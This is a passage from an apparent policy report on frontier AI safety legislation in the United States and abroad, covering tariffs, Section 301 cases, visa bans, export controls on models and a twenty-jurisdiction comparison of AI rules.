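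Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stricter law in November. It would let the government block risky training, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and make a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Its main effect would come before a model's release, the stage the Senate draft concentrates on.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Outside checks | Power to stop a model |
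|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None required | None |
| June 2026 order | In force, but voluntary | Government access for up to 30 days | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Before a House committee | Yearly audits, plus six-monthly assessments of the largest developers | Temporary suspension of training, release or internal use |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | Undecided | Blocking release |
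| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Outside testing and evaluators inside companies | Blocking risky training |
| EU AI Act | In force | Evaluation by the Commission | Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model in the EU |

### What the Democratic majorities could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trump can veto any bill until January 2029. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Even passing an ordinary bill usually takes 60 votes in the Senate, so they would need four Republicans there.

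They might instead offer Trump a federal override of state AI laws, which the White House has sought for a year, in exchange for binding safety duties. But Democrats seem to be moving away from that bargain. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one and to add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and without him the bill would be less likely to attract Republican votes.

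Congress can investigate without the president's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can subpoena company documents and call executives to testify, and they could demand the unpublished review framework from the White House. Foreign regulators might learn more about American developers from these hearings than from their own requests, if the committees publish what they find.

States may act sooner than Congress. After the elections, Democrats hold 30 governorships, and they gained full control of six more state governments. Any of these states could copy California's law or add the audits it lacks. Each new state law would give developers another reason to want a national standard, which might bring some Republicans back to the negotiations.

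### How far domestic duties answer the objections

The American measures weaken the argument that safety duties would severely harm American developers. The federal government asks for access to models before release, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors include three Republicans. The remaining objection is duplication, since a company that has passed an American assessment has reason to resent repeating it for the EU.

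The sovereignty argument holds up better because it concerns who makes the rules. A government can support a safety rule and still object when a foreign government imposes it. If Congress passed a strong law, American officials could keep objecting to foreign rules for Californian laboratories, and could add that those rules were now unnecessary because elected representatives had dealt with the danger.

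But American lawmakers claim the same power over foreign companies. The FRONTIER Act covers any "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained a frontier model, wherever the company is based. A French or Chinese developer with American customers would apparently have to report its incidents to the US government and, if large enough, pay for audits. An American official who supports the Act cannot consistently deny the EU the power to set safety duties for American developers that sell to Europeans. The official could still object to a foreign order that stopped training in California, since the order would control conduct inside the United States, not just access to a foreign market.

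For now, other governments have little reason to rely on American requirements instead of their own. The June order is voluntary, and its secret benchmark concerns hacking, so Chile could not learn from a good result whether a model gives safe medical advice. Even under the FRONTIER Act, the full assessments would go to American officials, and foreign regulators would see only the edited versions that developers published.

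## How the United States puts pressure on foreign regulators

American officials have responded to foreign technology rules with diplomatic letters, tariffs, visa bans, clauses in trade agreements and a court filing. They have aimed nearly all of these at digital taxes, competition law and rules on online speech. The clearest case of pressure against safety duties for AI developers is a letter. But a government drafting an AI safety law has to consider the other measures too, because American officials could use most of them against it.

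### The letter against the Code of Practice

In April 2025, while the EU's Code of Practice was still a draft, the US Mission to the EU (in effect the American embassy to the EU) wrote to the European Commission and several European governments to oppose it. The letter is not public, but a person familiar with it said that the Americans called the draft Code excessively burdensome and objected to the AI Act as a whole, according to *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. They asked the EU to suspend the Act's phased introduction until it had dealt with their concerns. A Commission spokesman confirmed only that the letter had arrived.

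The EU did not suspend the Act, and its duties for general-purpose models began on schedule that summer. The drafters may have softened some passages of the Code before publication, but outsiders cannot link any change to an American request without seeing the text of that request. The EU later postponed its rules for high-risk systems, a delay that European companies had also requested.

No one has reported any threat of a penalty in the letter, but European officials would have read it during a trade dispute in which President Trump was threatening much of the world with tariffs.

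### Tariff threats

Trump made his first formal move against digital rules in February 2025, when he signed a memorandum against the "overseas extortion" of American companies. He told the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which investigates foreign trade practices, to consider cases against countries with digital services taxes. That August he threatened additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes, legislation or regulations. He also threatened to restrict exports of American technology to these countries, which could have cut them off from Nvidia's and AMD's advanced chips (Velliet, 2026, *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*). In November his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that the EU would have to relax its technology rules if it wanted lower tariffs on steel and aluminium. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations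 Planning DSTs*, Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on EU countries that were planning new digital taxes.

The August 2025 threat was broad enough to cover an AI safety law, though Trump's main complaints were about taxes and fines. The threats affected the timing of European decisions more than their content. Velliet reports that the Commission delayed fines on Apple and Meta in April 2025, just before trade talks, and that the EU's trade commissioner intervened to delay a fine on Google that September. The Commission eventually imposed all three fines.

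A president can threaten a tariff at any time, but he needs a law that authorises him to impose it. Trump based many of his 2025 tariffs on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which he claimed let him set tariffs quickly and without hearings. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled those tariffs unlawful. He replaced them with a worldwide 10 per cent tariff under a law that allowed it only temporarily, from 24 February to 23 July. Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) reports that officials planned to rebuild the old tariffs with Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which requires an investigation first. Since the ruling, Trump has had no comparable way to tax a country's exports within days of a decision he dislikes.

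### Threats to European service companies

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules in the Digital Services Act. Later that month USTR warned that it would use "every tool at its disposal" if the EU and its members kept using discriminatory means to hold back American service providers. It named European companies that it said had enjoyed free access to the American market. According to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*, they included the software company SAP, the delivery company DHL and the AI developer Mistral.

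A tariff applies to goods, so it would hardly affect a company that sells software or access to a model. Section 301 also allows "fees or restrictions" on a foreign country's services, according to TechInformed's *U.S. threatens fees or restrictions on European service providers*. American officials could therefore impose fees or restrictions on Mistral in response to an EU decision about X, even though Mistral had no part in it. Threats like this can also lead European companies to lobby their own governments. When the French parliament considered raising France's digital tax in late 2025, wine and spirits producers campaigned against the increase because they feared American retaliation. They attached a letter from members of the US Congress to their own.

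USTR also warned that it would treat other countries the same way if they pursued "an EU-style strategy". The Commission replied that its rules apply fairly to every company operating in the EU. The day before the warning, the United States had paused a technology agreement with the UK, citing a lack of progress on trade barriers that included digital taxes. The think tank CEPA expected governments considering European-style rules to hesitate. USTR could not charge European service companies fees under Section 301 without an investigation, and almost a year later it had apparently not opened one into EU digital rules.

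### Visa bans and an intervention in court

American immigration law lets the Secretary of State keep out a foreigner whose entry could have serious consequences for foreign policy. On 23 December 2025 the State Department imposed visa bans on five Europeans. Velliet, citing the department's announcement, names Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four people from non-governmental organisations that oppose online hate and disinformation: Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of the German group HateAid. CSIS's *The New Containment Doctrine* describes the five as officials who had drafted EU laws and dates the bans to January 2026. This seems mistaken, because only Breton had held EU office, and he had already left it.

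Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, accused all five of taking part in a censorship campaign. The dispute was over the Digital Services Act, and none of the accusations concerned AI safety. Rubio said he might add more names. In Congress, the House Judiciary Committee has also put pressure on individuals by publishing reports that identify Commission staff who enforce the EU's digital rules and include their email addresses.

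The bans did not stop the Commission from enforcing the Digital Services Act. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding against the Chinese-founded platform TikTok. But such bans could matter more for AI, because a European official who could not visit American developers or attend meetings with American testers would be less useful to the AI Office. Staff who hope to work in America later might also hesitate to lead a case against an American developer.

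The US Justice Department tried a more conventional method in September 2026, when it applied to the EU's General Court to support X's challenge to the €120 million fine. It argued that the Commission was trying to extend its authority to companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission said it was ready to defend the fine, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The department could make the same argument for an American developer fined under the AI Act. Such an intervention would threaten the EU less than a tariff, because EU judges would decide the case.

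### How a Section 301 case leads to a tariff

Section 301 lets USTR act against a foreign government's practices if they burden or restrict American commerce, including services and investment. USTR can open a case itself or in response to a petition from any interested person, which it must answer within 45 days (Congressional Research Service, *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974*, 2026). An American AI developer could therefore petition against a foreign safety law. In May 2026, USTR's official list of cases, *Section 301 Investigations*, included a petition over South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang. Judging by the Congressional Research Service's list, USTR had not opened an investigation in response to that petition by early November.

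When USTR opens a case, it must publish a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and ask the foreign government for consultations. It invites comments and can hold a hearing. It then decides whether the foreign practice meets the legal test and what to do about it, normally within twelve months if no trade agreement is involved. USTR must act if the practice violates a trade agreement, or if it is "unjustifiable" and burdens American commerce. It can choose whether to act if the practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens American commerce.

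USTR can impose tariffs, charge fees on services, suspend trade concessions or negotiate an agreement for the foreign government to end the practice or provide compensation. It must let interested people comment on its proposal. The measures end after four years unless someone asks for them to continue and USTR reviews the case.

USTR could use this procedure even against an AI safety law that treats every developer alike, because it can find a practice unreasonable without finding that the practice discriminates. American trade law requires USTR's response to match the burden on American commerce only when action is mandatory. Action against a law that USTR merely considers unreasonable is discretionary, so USTR could impose a tariff worth far more than developers would spend on complying.

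The main cases of 2025 and 2026 progressed at very different speeds:

| Subject | Opened | Finding | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, including digital trade | 15 July 2025 | June 2026 | 25 per cent tariff from 22 July 2026, with exemptions |
| Forced labour, 60 economies | 12 March 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent from 24 July 2026 |
| Manufacturing overcapacity, 16 economies | 11 March 2026 | 25 November 2026, against 14 of them | Tariffs proposed, hearings from 25 January 2027 |
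| EU digital rules | Announced 24 July 2026, apparently not opened by late November | None | None |

Section 301 is slower than the emergency powers Trump claimed in 2025, but it can still produce a tariff in less than five months. The forced labour case took 134 days from opening to tariff, even though it covered 60 economies. USTR announced the final rates only hours before they took effect.

The Brazilian case is the only finished case that included digital trade. It also covered ethanol, corruption, deforestation and several other matters, so nobody can say how much of the 25 per cent tariff punished digital policy. CSIS connects the case with a bill on competition in digital markets, but the Brazilian government sent that bill to its Congress in September 2025, two months after USTR opened the investigation. Brazil had not withdrawn the bill when CSIS wrote about it in 2026.

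### The investigation Trump announced

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. According to Engadget's *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine*, Google had favoured its own travel and shopping tools in search results and stopped app developers from advertising other ways to pay. On 24 July Trump posted that the United States would "immediately initiate" a Section 301 investigation, which he said would reverse the penalties and probably lead to a substantial tariff. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reported that he was launching the investigation.

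USTR does not seem to have opened the investigation. The law requires a public notice, so USTR could not have opened it secretly. In early August a USTR official told Politico that the office planned to open the case soon, according to a summary by the Ukrainian news site iPress. The Congressional Research Service's list, updated on 2 November, includes all six investigations since Trump returned to office, and none concerns EU digital rules. On 28 November the Townhall opinion column *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) was still urging Trump to formally open the investigation.

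Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said in April 2026 that the European Commission was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the United States for what he thought was the first time. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) treats a Section 301 investigation as the step to take if those talks fail. After the Google fine, Greer complained that real dialogue needed a "ceasefire", according to Qazinform's *Trump threatens EU with trade probe over fines against US tech giants*. An investigation would probably conflict with the trade deal that Trump and the EU made at Turnberry, Scotland, in July 2025, according to a Politico report summarised in Lrytas' *„Politico“: Europa mokosi iš savo klaidų* (2026).

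By waiting, USTR keeps the threat without having to publish evidence or defend a finding in court. But the threat may weaken the longer USTR waits, since European officials can see that it has not acted on it.

USTR (2026) did announce a Section 301 finding against the EU on 25 November 2026, but it was about manufacturing. USTR found that government policies in 14 economies had created more factory capacity than a market would support. For the EU, it examined cars, chemicals and pharmaceuticals. It proposed tariffs of up to 15 per cent on EU goods, counting most existing duties towards that limit. According to the National Law Review (2026), the rate could rise to 20 per cent if USTR judged consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory.

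That higher rate could link the manufacturing case to digital rules. In the August 2025 joint statement setting out the Turnberry deal, the EU promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". If USTR counted this among the existing commitments, it could raise the tariff because of a digital law without opening a digital investigation. The Commission would dispute that reading, since it has always said that the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act were not part of the negotiations. A Commission spokesman quoted by Frankl (2026), in *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück*, denied that Europe causes overcapacity and said the EU expected the United States to respect the 15 per cent ceiling.

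### Digital clauses in trade agreements

With smaller countries, the United States has used tariff relief to obtain promises about future laws. CSIS found nearly identical digital clauses in several agreements. In the first, the country promises not to impose digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies "in law or in fact". In the second, it promises to facilitate digital trade, including by "refraining from measures that discriminate against U.S. digital services". The agreements differ in scope and legal force:

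| Countries | What they promised | Legal force, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina, Cambodia, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia | Both clauses | Binding once in force, but not yet in force |
| Malaysia | Both clauses, with a right to regulate in the public interest | The same |
| Ecuador, Thailand | Similar language | Framework only, not binding |
| Switzerland, Liechtenstein | No harmful digital services taxes | Framework only |

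Suppose that before selling a model in Malaysia, developers had to test whether it could help someone make biological weapons, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The rule would apply equally to American, Chinese and French developers, so it would not discriminate in law. If American officials argued that it discriminated in practice because many of the developers were American, their case would be weak, since several developers above the threshold come from other countries. The phrase "in law or in fact" also appears only in the clause on taxes, although a tribunal might still read the other clause to cover practical effects.

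The risk would be greater if Malaysia exempted its own developers, or set a local revenue threshold so high that only American companies reached it. Malaysia could defend a real safety measure by citing the sentence in its agreement on its right to regulate in the public interest, though CSIS doubts how much that sentence protects. The other agreements have no such sentence, but those countries could still argue that they promised only not to discriminate and never gave up the power to protect the public.

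The outcome of such a dispute may depend more on who decides it than on the clause's wording. According to CSIS, the agreements do not specify how the United States would enforce the clauses. USTR could decide on its own that a law broke the agreement and open a Section 301 case. It might then have to retaliate, because Section 301 requires action when a country violates a trade agreement. Even if a neutral safety duty did not breach the clause, a small country could still have to persuade USTR of that.

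### Cutting off access to American models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department was worried that users could get round the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) says that the United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips used to train one. By 1 July the department had reversed its decision on Fable 5.

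The order was a security measure unrelated to foreign AI rules, but it showed that an American agency could cut off a foreign hospital's or bank's access to a model overnight. A government that depends on American models now has to consider that possibility when it disagrees with the United States, even if nobody mentions it.

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such orders drive foreign customers towards Chinese and open-weight models. They cite the Chinese developer Z.ai, which released an open-weight model the day after the order and advertised its freedom from borders, and similar announcements in Brazil and Japan. The order can at most have influenced when and how these organisations announced their models, because training a leading model takes longer than a day. The lasting effect depends on whether customers switch, which takes longer to see.

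An order like this could also hinder foreign regulators. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, but the United States would consider most of the AI Office's staff and outside experts foreign nationals. If the United States barred all foreigners from a model, its developer could not obey both the order and the Commission. It would risk a fine in Europe for refusing access or criminal penalties at home for granting it. Most American developers would probably obey their own government.

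The AI Office would need that evaluation less if the developer had also withdrawn the model from Europe, but it would still need access to investigate an earlier accident or to decide whether the model was safe to sell there again. The problem would be worse for bodies that test models by agreement, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, because a developer could refuse them without breaking any law. The Commerce Department could avoid these problems by licensing access for foreign regulators, but then it would decide which regulators could do their work.

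Chips are another possible source of pressure. In early 2026 the department considered requiring its approval for exports of AI chips worldwide, though it seems to have suspended the plan in March. A European regulator would probably need American chips to test open-weight models on its own computers.

### Comparing a tariff with a fine

A European government might worry more about a tariff than about the money at stake in an AI case. The EU has recently exported roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States. The two rates in USTR's overcapacity proposal differ by five percentage points. If USTR added that much to the tariff and trade did not fall, the extra duty would be about €25 billion a year before exemptions. Lawfare estimates that the maximum AI Act fine for Alphabet would be a single payment of just over €9 billion.

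Exemptions would reduce the duty considerably, because the overcapacity proposal excludes goods that already have their own tariffs, including cars, steel and patented medicines, which Europe exports in large quantities. But USTR would have to exempt nearly two-thirds of the €500 billion before a year's extra duty fell below €9 billion.

A tariff would also fall on different companies. The developer that broke the rules pays an AI Act fine, but a tariff hits makers of machinery or cheese, who have nothing to do with AI and can complain to their own governments. If a planned fine of €1 billion created a 4 per cent chance of the extra tariff for one year, the expected duty would equal the fine. This helps explain why a trade commissioner might want to delay the announcement, though it does not mean that the Commission should drop the case, because fines are meant to make models safer, not to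 raise money.

American importers would pay the €25 billion in duty at the border, so it does not measure Europe's loss. The importers would either absorb the duty, raise their prices or persuade their suppliers to charge less. If European exporters cut their prices enough to cover a fifth of the duty, they would lose €5 billion a year plus the profit on any lost sales, and Americans would pay the other €20 billion.

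### What limits the pressure

American importers and shoppers therefore have reason to oppose a tariff meant to protect technology companies, and they can object during a Section 301 case. USTR received 1,070 comments and heard nearly 140 witnesses in the overcapacity investigations, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *U.S. Trade Representative Issues Determination In Structural Excess Capacity Investigations* (2026). The Democratic majorities in the new Congress may be more willing to listen to these objections, and members have already introduced bills that would require Congress to review tariffs. Trump could veto such a bill, and he does not need Congress to start a Section 301 case. Some Democrats also share his complaint. At a House hearing in December 2025, Lou Correa of California said the EU had put a target on the backs of American companies.

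Importers and foreign companies can also challenge tariffs in American courts, as the Supreme Court's ruling on emergency tariffs showed. A Section 301 tariff has a firmer legal basis than an emergency tariff, but USTR would have to explain in writing how the foreign rule burdens American commerce. That would be awkward if the rule required a developer to test its model for dangers that the US government also tests for.

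The EU's strongest reply would be its anti-coercion instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when a foreign government uses or threatens trade or investment measures to make the EU or a member state change a policy. A tariff meant to reverse the Google fine or stop enforcement of the AI Act would seem to qualify. A visa ban probably would not, since it restricts neither trade nor investment. The EU can respond with tariffs, limits on foreign services and investment, exclusion from public contracts or restrictions on intellectual property rights, so it could target American technology companies directly.

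The procedure is slow. The Commission normally has up to four months to examine the case, and then the member states decide by qualified majority whether coercion has taken place. That majority usually requires 15 of the 27 states, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. One state friendly to Washington could not block the decision, but several large ones could. The EU must also try to settle the matter through talks before it retaliates. Measures against American AI services would hurt the European companies that use those services, which makes the threat of retaliation less believable.

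So far the EU has preferred to negotiate. Velliet mentions calls to use the instrument, but Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, described the Commission's approach in August 2026 as playing for time through dialogue. That approach became easier after the Supreme Court struck down the largest tariffs. A country like Chile can also negotiate, but its market is too small for a threat of retaliation to worry the United States, and a tariff on its exports could cost it far more than a safety rule for foreign developers would be worth.

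## What other governments have enacted, and how far American pressure explains it

Few governments have passed strict safety laws for AI developers. American officials have spent nearly two years discouraging foreign technology rules, but that pressure does not fully explain the lack of strict laws. Some governments had settled on mild rules before it began, and others had their own reasons for delay.

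### Twenty jurisdictions compared

An August 2026 working paper by Schwab and colleagues is the fullest record of what these governments have enacted. It covers twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer: the EU, France, Germany, the UK and Switzerland; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru; Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan; Israel and the United Arab Emirates; and Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

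Five researchers searched each jurisdiction's laws, official guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026. A document counted if it defined general-purpose AI, or a recognised type such as generative AI, as the thing it governed, or if it dealt with a risk specific to such models. People losing control of an AI system and AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always qualified as such risks. This gave 101 documents. The researchers then extracted every section on one of four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, prohibiting uses or abilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each of the 382 provisions they found, they recorded who had to act, what the text required and whether it was binding law. They also recorded where a full search had found nothing, to distinguish governments with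 no rule from those nobody had checked.

Only 85 of the 382 provisions (22 per cent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them, Brazil 18, the UK 12 and South Korea 8. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. Many of the binding provisions have little to do with developers. All 12 British provisions are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

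The study found 136 provisions on evaluation. Most let an organisation assess itself, and only six are binding. Two of the six set up institutions without requiring anyone to test anything. A third covers the AI Office's own checks on certain systems before sale, and a fourth requires audits of the impact assessments that Brazilian courts make of their own AI. The last two, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model.

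The paper's abstract nevertheless states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer. The wording of Article 30 probably explains the contradiction. The article mainly lets the government support voluntary testing and certification. It also requires companies that offer AI for sensitive uses, such as healthcare, to make an effort to obtain certification first. That duty is binding in form, but a ministry would struggle to penalise a company for making too little effort. It also depends on how people will use the AI, not on what the model can do. The study classes South Korea's firmer duty, to assess and reduce the risks of the most heavily trained models, as risk assessment rather than evaluation. The abstract is therefore right if only duties with real force count, though the count of two is correct as a matter of legal form.

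Most bodies that test AI models have no power to act on the results. The study classes nine bodies as dedicated AI regulators, but five of them, the UK's AI Security Institute and its Canadian, German, Indian and Australian counterparts, cannot enforce anything. If the British institute found that a model gave useful help with a biological weapon, it could tell the developer and publish the finding, but it could not order a change. Only the EU's AI Office can do that. The British institute also depends on developers to submit their models.

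The other subjects have similar gaps. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to send the results to a named authority. In the nineteen jurisdictions other than the EU itself, no domestic law in force requires a model's provider to report a serious AI incident. The study found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use and only 24 forbid an ability. One concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive hacking. More than half do not specify who would detect a breach.

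The researchers counted each section of a document separately, so a law that spreads five duties over five sections scores higher than one that lists them together. Australia has 45 provisions and South Korea 16, but South Korea's law demands much more of developers. The four subjects come partly from the AI Act, which helps explain why the EU covers them best. The study leaves out defence, court rulings and companies' voluntary promises. Anthropic's Claude helped extract about four-fifths of the records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

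The study also measures what texts require rather than what companies do. Japan has no binding provision, yet a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". A low score for binding law may therefore understate the pressure a government can apply, at least to companies that need its goodwill.

### What would count as evidence of American influence

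Schwab and colleagues do not try to explain why governments chose these rules. Canada's digital services tax provides an example of good evidence of American influence. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Two days later Canada dropped it, and its finance department said it had done so to advance the talks.

For no AI safety law is the evidence of American influence as clear as this. In most cases, the evidence is that American officials complained and a government later did less than it had planned. The same sequence could have occurred if the government had changed its mind for domestic reasons.

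### The EU's Code of Practice and the AI Omnibus

The US government opposed the Code of Practice more clearly than any other AI safety measure. The Code went ahead despite the American letter of April 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties behind it began on schedule.

The EU did delay other parts of the AI Act. The AI Omnibus, the package of amendments that also banned sexual deepfake systems, postponed the rules for high-risk uses. According to Help Net Security, it moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

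The delay had mostly European causes. Jordamøn (2026), in *LLMs on Lockdown*, reports that the technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were not ready, and that Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied to remove regulated products from the Act entirely, with backing from France and Italy. The dispute nearly prevented a deal, which negotiators reached at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May 2026. The details are uncertain because this is a newsletter's account of private lobbying, but they fit what the EU delayed. It postponed the rules for AI in machines, a delay from which German manufacturers had much to gain, and kept the original dates for the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on foreign developers. If the Commission had mainly been trying to please Washington, it would have delayed the general-purpose duties instead.

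The general-purpose rules had no finished technical standards either, but developers could follow the Code instead. The Omnibus weakened the Code in one respect. Schwab and colleagues note that it removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, which could have extended the Code beyond its signatories. This helps Meta, which refused to sign. The stated reason for removing the power was that such codes have limited legal effect, and no public evidence connects the change to an American request.

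The EU also dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission announced this in its annual work programme in February 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement on the proposal. Vice President Vance attacked European regulation in Paris the same week, but his speech probably did not prompt the decision. The Commission must have prepared the programme before he spoke, and the proposal had been stuck for over two years.

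The Commission has publicly refused to bargain over its laws. In Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025), the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the rules were "democratically adopted" and that the EU would protect its "tech sovereignty". But three months earlier, he had intervened to delay a fine on Google. American pressure has therefore affected when the EU enforces its technology laws, but there is much less evidence that it changed the AI Act's text.

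The Atlantic Council's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* argues that American influence is broader, because commitments made to avoid American tariffs and export controls already shape European AI policy. Its examples are promises to buy large numbers of American AI chips and to invest hundreds of billions of euros in the United States. These commitments affect Europe's budget and its choice of suppliers, but they do not change any safety duty. They could still make officials more cautious about enforcement, since a country that has just committed money to secure good relations has more to lose from a dispute.

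### The UK's postponed bill

The evidence of American influence is stronger in the UK. In July 2024 the new Labour government promised legislation on the developers of the most powerful models. Two years later the UK still had no general AI law. In February 2025 the British press, citing unnamed Labour figures, reported that ministers had delayed the bill to stay in step with the Trump administration and avoid making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The same month, the UK joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris summit's declaration.

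Officials gave other reasons. The government said the Paris text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Ministers later said they wanted a broader AI bill, which would take longer. They were also in a dispute with musicians and writers over AI and copyright.

The press accounts describe ministers anticipating American displeasure rather than giving in to a threat. The United States paused a technology agreement with the UK in December 2025, but that was ten months after the reported delay and cannot have caused it. Hopes for investment are hard to separate from fear of displeasing Washington, because many of the companies that ministers wanted to attract were American, and either motive would have given them a reason to postpone the bill.

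Britain was less cautious about some other rules that affect American companies. Ofcom opened its investigation of X in January 2026, and in April Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act, one of the two laws that contain the UK's binding provisions on AI. The government seems more willing to risk a dispute over sexual images and crime, where British voters can see the victims, than over tests for dangers that have not yet happened.

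### South Korea, Brazil and Canada

South Korea's National Assembly passed its Framework Act in December 2024, before Trump returned to office. The text already set the very low maximum fine, so his administration's pressure cannot explain it. The law's full title puts developing AI before building trust, which suggests that legislators wanted to help Korean companies as well as restrain them. The ministry said its later pause on fines was meant to give companies time to prepare.

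American officials have pressed South Korea hard over a separate bill on how online platforms treat their merchants. CSIS reports that Korean lawmakers kept the bill narrow partly to avoid a confrontation, and that the United States objected anyway. This dispute might well lead the ministry that enforces South Korea's AI law to be lenient with American developers. So far that is only a plausible guess, because the ministry has been just as lenient with Korean companies.

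Brazil's general AI bill dates from 2023. The Senate passed it in December 2024, and in July 2026 it was still in committee in the lower house. By then the United States had imposed a tariff after an investigation that covered Brazil's digital trade. A US House committee had also written to Brazil's finance ministry to complain that a separate bill, on competition in digital markets, would "mainly capture American platforms".

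American officials attacked Brazil's competition bill more directly than its AI bill, yet CSIS found that Brazil had not withdrawn the competition bill. That makes it less likely that American pressure stopped the AI bill. Brazilian institutions also kept making binding AI rules during the dispute. The body that governs the courts issued rules on judicial AI in 2025, and the electoral court issued rules on synthetic campaign material in 2026. However, neither set of rules binds model developers, so American developers had little reason to object.

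Canada's AI bill lapsed in January 2025, before Trump took office, along with other unfinished legislation when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament suspended. In its 2026 AI strategy, Canada promised to expand its safety institute but did not require developers to submit anything to the institute. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the government was unlikely to propose another general AI law because it prioritised commercialising AI. The expert added that Canada's voluntary code has little effect because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

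The Canadian government, which gave up its digital tax, may also have hesitated to revive the AI bill, but the only evidence for this is that one followed the other. The expert's explanation at least comes from someone who knows Canadian policy, though it is a single anonymous opinion.

Chile's AI bill has also met domestic resistance. Two experts told the researchers that the bill would probably go no further in its present form. One said that the government's revised text was closely modelled on the EU's AI Act, and that academics, companies and civil society groups all opposed it at public hearings. The government that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill.

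### Leicht's argument against regulating from abroad

American pressure might stop a government from enforcing a law even where it did little to shape that law. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that middle powers should give up trying to constrain frontier developers in the United States and China. Leicht is writing for AI safety advocates, many of whom want these countries to use their markets as leverage.

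Leicht accepts that, as a legal principle, the AI Act only sets conditions for selling in Europe, but thinks this makes little practical difference. If a developer cannot afford to build a separate model for Europe, those conditions determine how it builds the model for everyone.

Leicht does not expect such rules to survive serious enforcement. Developers will accept a duty that is easy to meet, but if it becomes burdensome, they can ask the US administration for help and use their own economic weight. Leicht expects the EU to then give way. He praises the Code's safety chapter as an effective way to implement the Act, but doubts that the Act's transparency rules add enough to California's SB 53 to justify the effort.

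Part of Leicht's explanation is that foreign technology rules work best when few politicians notice them. Mid-level officials agree on technical duties, companies build their procedures around them, and by the time opponents organise, the rules are hard to remove. He suggests that Europe's data protection law succeeded in this way. AI is now too prominent for that. Governments treat it as a matter of national power, and American officials watch for foreign rules that bind their companies. He does not expect a Democratic administration to welcome such rules either.

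He also argues that trying does damage. Advocates of safety rules in the United States have to defend themselves against the charge that they are importing European government. Those in middle powers lose credibility on other subjects by asking leaders to use scarce influence with Washington on a benefit that mostly goes to the rest of the world. Leicht would have them work instead on defences against criminals who use AI, the loss of jobs and income to American companies, and national AI strategies. He allows that a middle power that became strong this way might one day influence development.

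### How the prediction has fared in Europe

The AI Office's letters of August 2026, and its later questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, are the best available test of whether the EU will enforce its rules against American developers. Virkkunen convened the European Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, before the later questions, according to Punto Informatico. The Commission says most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code and are applying it, though it has an interest in saying so.

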